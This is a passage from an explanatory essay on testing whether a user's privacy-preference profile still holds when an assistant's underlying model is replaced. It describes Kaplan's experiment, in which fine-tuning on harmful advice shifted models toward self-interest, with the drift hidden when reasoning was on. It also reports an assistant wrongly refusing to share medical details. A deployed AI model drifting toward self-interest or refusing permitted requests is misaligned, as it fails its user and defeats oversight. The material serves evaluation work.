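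The smallest detectable change is the change that the test has an 80% chance of detecting. It equals 2.8 standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the chance variation in the result. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection.) For self-interest it was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning and between 6.5 and 11 points in Llama and in Qwen without reasoning. Halving it would take four times as many questions. Adding wordings of the same questions would help much less, since a model tends to answer them alike. The agent study's margins of error may be too narrow for the same reason, since its 96 items came from only 12 scenarios.

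When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change could still be present. For example, he could say that, with reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score after training on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of its score after training on correct advice.

That condition mattered a great deal. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest.

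| Share of harmful advice in training | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice passed with reasoning on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower without it. Activation measurements also showed that most of the internal change had already happened at 75%. In another run, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off midway, reduced the drift from about 21 points to 5. Reasoning may help because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly.

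Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money. If an operator tests Ruth's assistant with reasoning on and later turns it off, the test results no longer describe the assistant she is using.

An earlier trial run shows the risk of relying on a single overall score. The harmful training produced no detectable change across seven tendencies combined, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

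Kaplan caused these changes deliberately in two small models and did not test updates by a provider. None of his models was following a value specification, so it is an open question whether reasoning would also hide differences in how two models apply a profile. An operator can still apply the same logic to a specification, using a deleted or reversed sentence as the dose and checking whether the test detects it.

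### Running old cases and rewriting what fails

Companies that build software on language models already have routines for replacing the models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at Tursio, whose product turns questions in ordinary language into database searches. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting that model down, but only three months for a later one, GPT-4.5-preview.

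The old prompts passed all of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Many of the failures came from requirements missing from the prompts. For example, a question about a trend "over time" implies that the results should be in date order, but GPT-4.1 often left out the date ordering. OpenAI warned in its guide that GPT-4.1 would follow instructions more closely and be less likely to infer unstated rules.

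Tursio's routine has five steps:

1. Run a set of test cases on the new model and find the failures.
2. Rewrite the prompts responsible.
3. Use the provider's guide to the new model when rewriting.
4. Run the cases again, and repeat until all of them pass.
5. Run the tests for the existing product. If any fail, add similar cases to the set and start over.

One of the old prompts contained three short instructions and some examples. Its replacement specified the output format, added a list of rules and explicitly told the model to infer what a question implied. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test, so the failures could be fixed by rewriting the prompts. But a team that keeps rewriting until every test passes will always reach 100%, so the score is weak evidence about questions outside the tests.

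Ruth's profile also depends on unstated inferences. It allows her assistant to share medical details with "the clinicians who treat her". The old model may have included a receptionist at the clinic in that group, and a more literal model may not.

Comparing a new model with the old one requires a record of the old model's behavior, which is hard to produce once the provider has withdrawn that model. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises developers to save the old model's output before the change and compare it with the new model's. It also recommends numbering each prompt version, keeping a log of changes and loading the version that matches the model in use. Developers who keep prompts on a server can try a new prompt on a small group of users and return to the old prompt if the new one fails.

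Rewriting a prompt for a new model is not always worthwhile. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for customer service staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. They tried several ways of adapting the old prompt to one of the replacements, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but no adapted prompt was clearly better than the original. Amazon's automatic tool lowered the share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points on a public set of questions. Prompts from another optimizer raised it by 7 to 8 points on the company's own questions but not on the public set, and they made the model answer "I don't know" about three times as often. Tursio's prompts may have needed more repair because they had to produce exact database instructions rather than answers in ordinary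 sentences.

### When another model does the scoring

Both companies needed to know which answers were right, but Verint has too many for people to check them all. Casey and colleagues had three people grade a sample of answers, then used those grades to measure the errors of automatic judges.

Suppose a judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the incorrect ones. If a model's true rate of correct answers is c, the judge will report

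c × t + (1 − c) × f.

The reported difference between two models is therefore (t − f) times the true difference. On Verint's own questions, the best judge had t = 0.905 and f = 0.375, so a true difference of 10 points would be reported as 5.3. A widely used answer-relevance score had t = 0.810 and f = 0.812. It accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones, so it could not have detected any difference. These estimates are rough because they come from only 55 graded answers.

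A poor judge makes a change in behavior look smaller than it is, even when the same judge scores both the old and new models. Kaplan argues for using an imperfect judge on the grounds that its errors cancel in this comparison, but they cancel only if the behavior hasn't changed and the judge treats both models' answers alike. An operator who uses a model to score Ruth's assistant should first check how often that model agrees with Ruth.

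### Keeping what worked

Rewriting a prompt to fix its failures can break the parts that worked. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, call this instruction loss. Their method, TRAS, treats the move to a new model as a problem with a constraint:

minimize R_T(p), subject to p ∈ N(p_S*).

Here p is a prompt, R_T(p) is its expected error on the target model, and p_S* is the prompt tuned for the source model. N(p_S*) is the set of prompts that keep the successful parts of p_S*.

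The researchers define that set through written advice rather than numbers. In each round, a language model reviews the target's mistakes and proposes corrections. It also reviews the correct answers, lists the parts of the prompt that seem to have produced them, and advises leaving those parts alone. The method collects more than one version of each kind of advice, condenses them and rewrites the prompt accordingly. The model doing the rewriting is strongly advised to respect the constraint, but nothing enforces it.

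Davari and colleagues moved prompts from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o on five reasoning tasks. In one, about a table of penguins, the old prompt scored 95.8% on the new model. After 15 rounds of rewriting based only on mistakes, the score fell to 92.3%. Using TRAS instead raised it to 98.0%. Across the five tasks, TRAS scored 2.6 to 12.2 points higher than rewriting from mistakes alone.

The old prompt's contribution is less clear because that comparison started every method from it. In a separate comparison that rewrote prompts using only mistakes, a plain default prompt ended at 79.0% on a geometric shapes task, while the prompt carried over from GPT-3.5-turbo ended at 75.1%, so target calibration may explain much of the final performance. A fair test of what the old prompt adds would also run TRAS from the default prompt.

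The constraint seems more important for values than for reasoning tasks. An instruction for solving puzzles only has to produce right answers, but the sentences in Ruth's profile are also claims about her. If most of the test cases involve intrusive apps, an optimizer could improve the new model's score by adding "Ruth trusts nobody with her data." That would make the profile false, and the error would carry over to every later model that uses the profile. For a profile, R_T could measure disagreement with Ruth's own choices, and N could contain only versions in which she has approved every statement.

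### What the transfer matrix measured

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied whether researchers can learn about closed models by examining open ones. They used an automatic optimizer to tune a system prompt for each of 11 models, then gave each prompt to the other ten. Across the 110 cases in which a model received another model's prompt, the mean change in accuracy was −1.4%, which seems encouraging for portability.

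The figure compares the receiving model's accuracy under a borrowed prompt with its accuracy under a plain, untuned one, so it does not show how much worse the borrowed prompt is than one tuned for that model. Suppose a model scores 58% with the plain prompt, 63% with a prompt tuned for it and 56.6% with a prompt tuned for another model. The table would record a change of −1.4 points, although the borrowed prompt is 6.4 points worse than the model's own. On average, prompts tuned for one model made the others slightly less accurate than the plain prompt did.

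The task also had little to do with values. The models classified 400 pairs of texts by whether one text supported the other, contradicted it or did neither. Prompts tuned for this task contain advice on logic and nothing about a person.

Although accuracy hardly changed, many individual answers did. On average, models gave the same answer with the borrowed prompt as with the plain one 90.4% of the time.

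Chlenski and colleagues also gave all 11 models the same ten alternative prompts and measured how each prompt shifted the log odds of the answers. A score of 1 would mean that the shifts in one model perfectly predicted those in another. The average was 0.092, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3. The models' answers agreed much better, at 0.480. Changing the instructions therefore affected the models in mostly unrelated ways, even though they often gave the same answers. The persona in the agent study fits this pattern, since it had a clear effect on one model and almost none on the other two.

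Borrowed prompts also tended to move some models toward the answers of the model that the prompt came from. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the correlation was 0.71. However, the calculation subtracts the receiving model's original answers from both of the quantities it compares, which can create a positive correlation by itself. Shuffling the prompts among the models would show how much of the effect is real, which could help an operator judge whether a borrowed prompt can make a new model behave like the old one.

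### Whose answers count as correct

All these methods score the new model against a reference set of answers. The old model's output is the easiest reference to obtain, and it is the right one for software that expects a fixed format.

Tuning a new model to match the old one can preserve mistakes in its values. In the agent study, moving from GLM to Gemma counts as drift and fails the test of preserved identity, yet the agent followed the rules more often afterwards. An operator who tuned the new agent to match the old one would teach it to break the rules more often. In Verint's approach, Casey and colleagues avoid this by using the old model to set the minimum acceptable quality but having people decide which answers are correct.

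The corresponding authority for a profile is Ruth. Asking her takes effort, but to learn whether the new model is better for her, an operator needs to ask only about the cases on which the two models differ. When both models do the same thing, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cannot affect which model agrees with her more often. If the models differ on 12 of 100 past requests and Ruth sides with the new model on 8 and the old one on 4, fidelity has risen by 4 percentage points.

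This shortcut cannot reveal mistakes that the models share. Finding those requires asking Ruth about some of the other 88 decisions. If she objects to one in a random ten, the best estimate is about nine shared mistakes, but the sample is so small that the true number could be from one to nearly forty.

Her answers may also differ from those she gave before. Sometimes she has changed her mind, as she did about the alarm company after her fall, so her old answers and the profile are out of date. Sometimes the case is close and she might answer either way on a given day. Asking her a few questions twice, some days apart, gives an estimate of how often this happens. If she repeats her answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and her inconsistencies are random, even a model that always predicted her settled view would match a single set of her answers only about 95% of the time.

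How the operator asks can also influence her answer. If the operator shows her what the old assistant did, she may approve it because it is familiar or sounds reasonable. Asking what she wants before she sees either model's decision is safer. She might still give answers that she would regret in a real situation, so her past corrections of the assistant are useful evidence too.

It can be reasonable to keep the old model as the reference when Ruth has come to rely on its habits. If the old model always asked before sending anything to her daughter, a new assistant that sends the right things without asking may unsettle her. But being asked first is her preference, so the operator can write it into the profile and test it like the others.

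### A test plan for Ruth's profile

Suppose Ruth's operator has three months before the old model shuts down. The numbers below are invented, except those calculated from the others.

To record the starting point, the operator stores the profile under a version number, along with the old model's name, its reasoning setting and all the other text that the software adds to each request. The record also includes the old model's decisions on past requests.

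The test set has 40 situations: 12 requests from apps and companies, 10 from clinics and pharmacies, 6 from family and neighbors, 6 from the alarm company and 6 about Ruth's medicines. Each has three wordings, and some add pressure, such as a caller who insists that a form is overdue. The assistant can share information, refuse or ask Ruth, and it acts through copies of its real tools that send nothing outside. The operator sets aside 20 of the situations and does not use them when rewriting the profile.

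Before seeing any model's decisions, Ruth says what she would want in each of the 40 situations. A week later she answers ten of them again. Where her answers differ, the operator asks whether she has changed her mind. If she is unsure, the correct action in that situation becomes asking her.

Both models get all 120 prompts with and without the profile, and with and without reasoning. Each model runs every combination twice, for a total of 1,920 runs across both models. The two repeats serve as the null test.

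To check that the test works, the operator deletes the sentence about clinicians and reruns the clinic cases, then replaces it with a sentence that forbids sharing with clinicians and runs the cases again. If neither change affects the decisions, either the model is ignoring the sentence or the cases do not test it, so passing them would be little evidence that the model follows the original sentence.

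**The test can miss small changes.** For each situation, the operator subtracts the old model's rate of agreement with Ruth from the new model's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error over 40 situations is 0.3 / √40, or 0.047, and the smallest detectable change is 2.8 times that, about 13 percentage points. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 280 situations, far too many to ask Ruth to answer. The test would therefore miss a drift as small as those in the agent study. The operator can pool results from many users to look for small average changes, but that would not show how agreement with Ruth changed.

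It makes more sense for her to choose a few decisions that must not go wrong, such as giving her location to an app or withholding her medication list from her cardiologist. If the assistant handles one of these correctly in 60 independent runs, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 5%, because a model that failed 5% of the time would pass all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

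**Read the results.** Each situation counts as right if most of the runs match what Ruth wanted.

| Situations out of 40 | Old model, with reasoning | New model, with reasoning | New model, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the profile | 24 | 27 | 25 |
| Right with the profile | 33 | 36 | 30 |
| Right on the old model, now wrong | | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong on the old model, now right | | 5 | 4 |

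With reasoning, the new model gets three more situations right than the old one did. This 7.5-point gain is smaller than the test can reliably detect, so the operator cannot claim that the new model will serve Ruth better. Without reasoning, the new model makes seven new mistakes, which justifies keeping reasoning on unless further runs show that they were due to chance.

The operator examines individual answers only for the 20 working situations. One of the two new mistakes is among them: the assistant refused to send the medication list to a clinic to which Ruth's doctor had just referred her. The assistant refuses again in 19 of 20 more runs, so the mistake is not a chance result. The operator proposes a clearer sentence for the profile: "She shares medical details freely with any clinician she has agreed to see, including a new one." Ruth confirms that this is true of her. The operator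 then reruns the working situations to check that nothing else has broken, and afterwards runs the 20 that were set aside.

As a control for target calibration, the operator also writes a new profile using only Ruth's answers to the working situations. If the new profile does as well as the repaired one on the situations set aside, the old text added little beyond those answers.

**Release and continued checks.** The new profile and the new model are released together, and the old pair stays available until the shutdown date. Tests of the decisions that must not go wrong are repeated every month, since a provider can change a model's behavior without changing its name. Ruth's answers also need a date, because a test that still used her old answer about the alarm company would fail an assistant for doing what she now wants.
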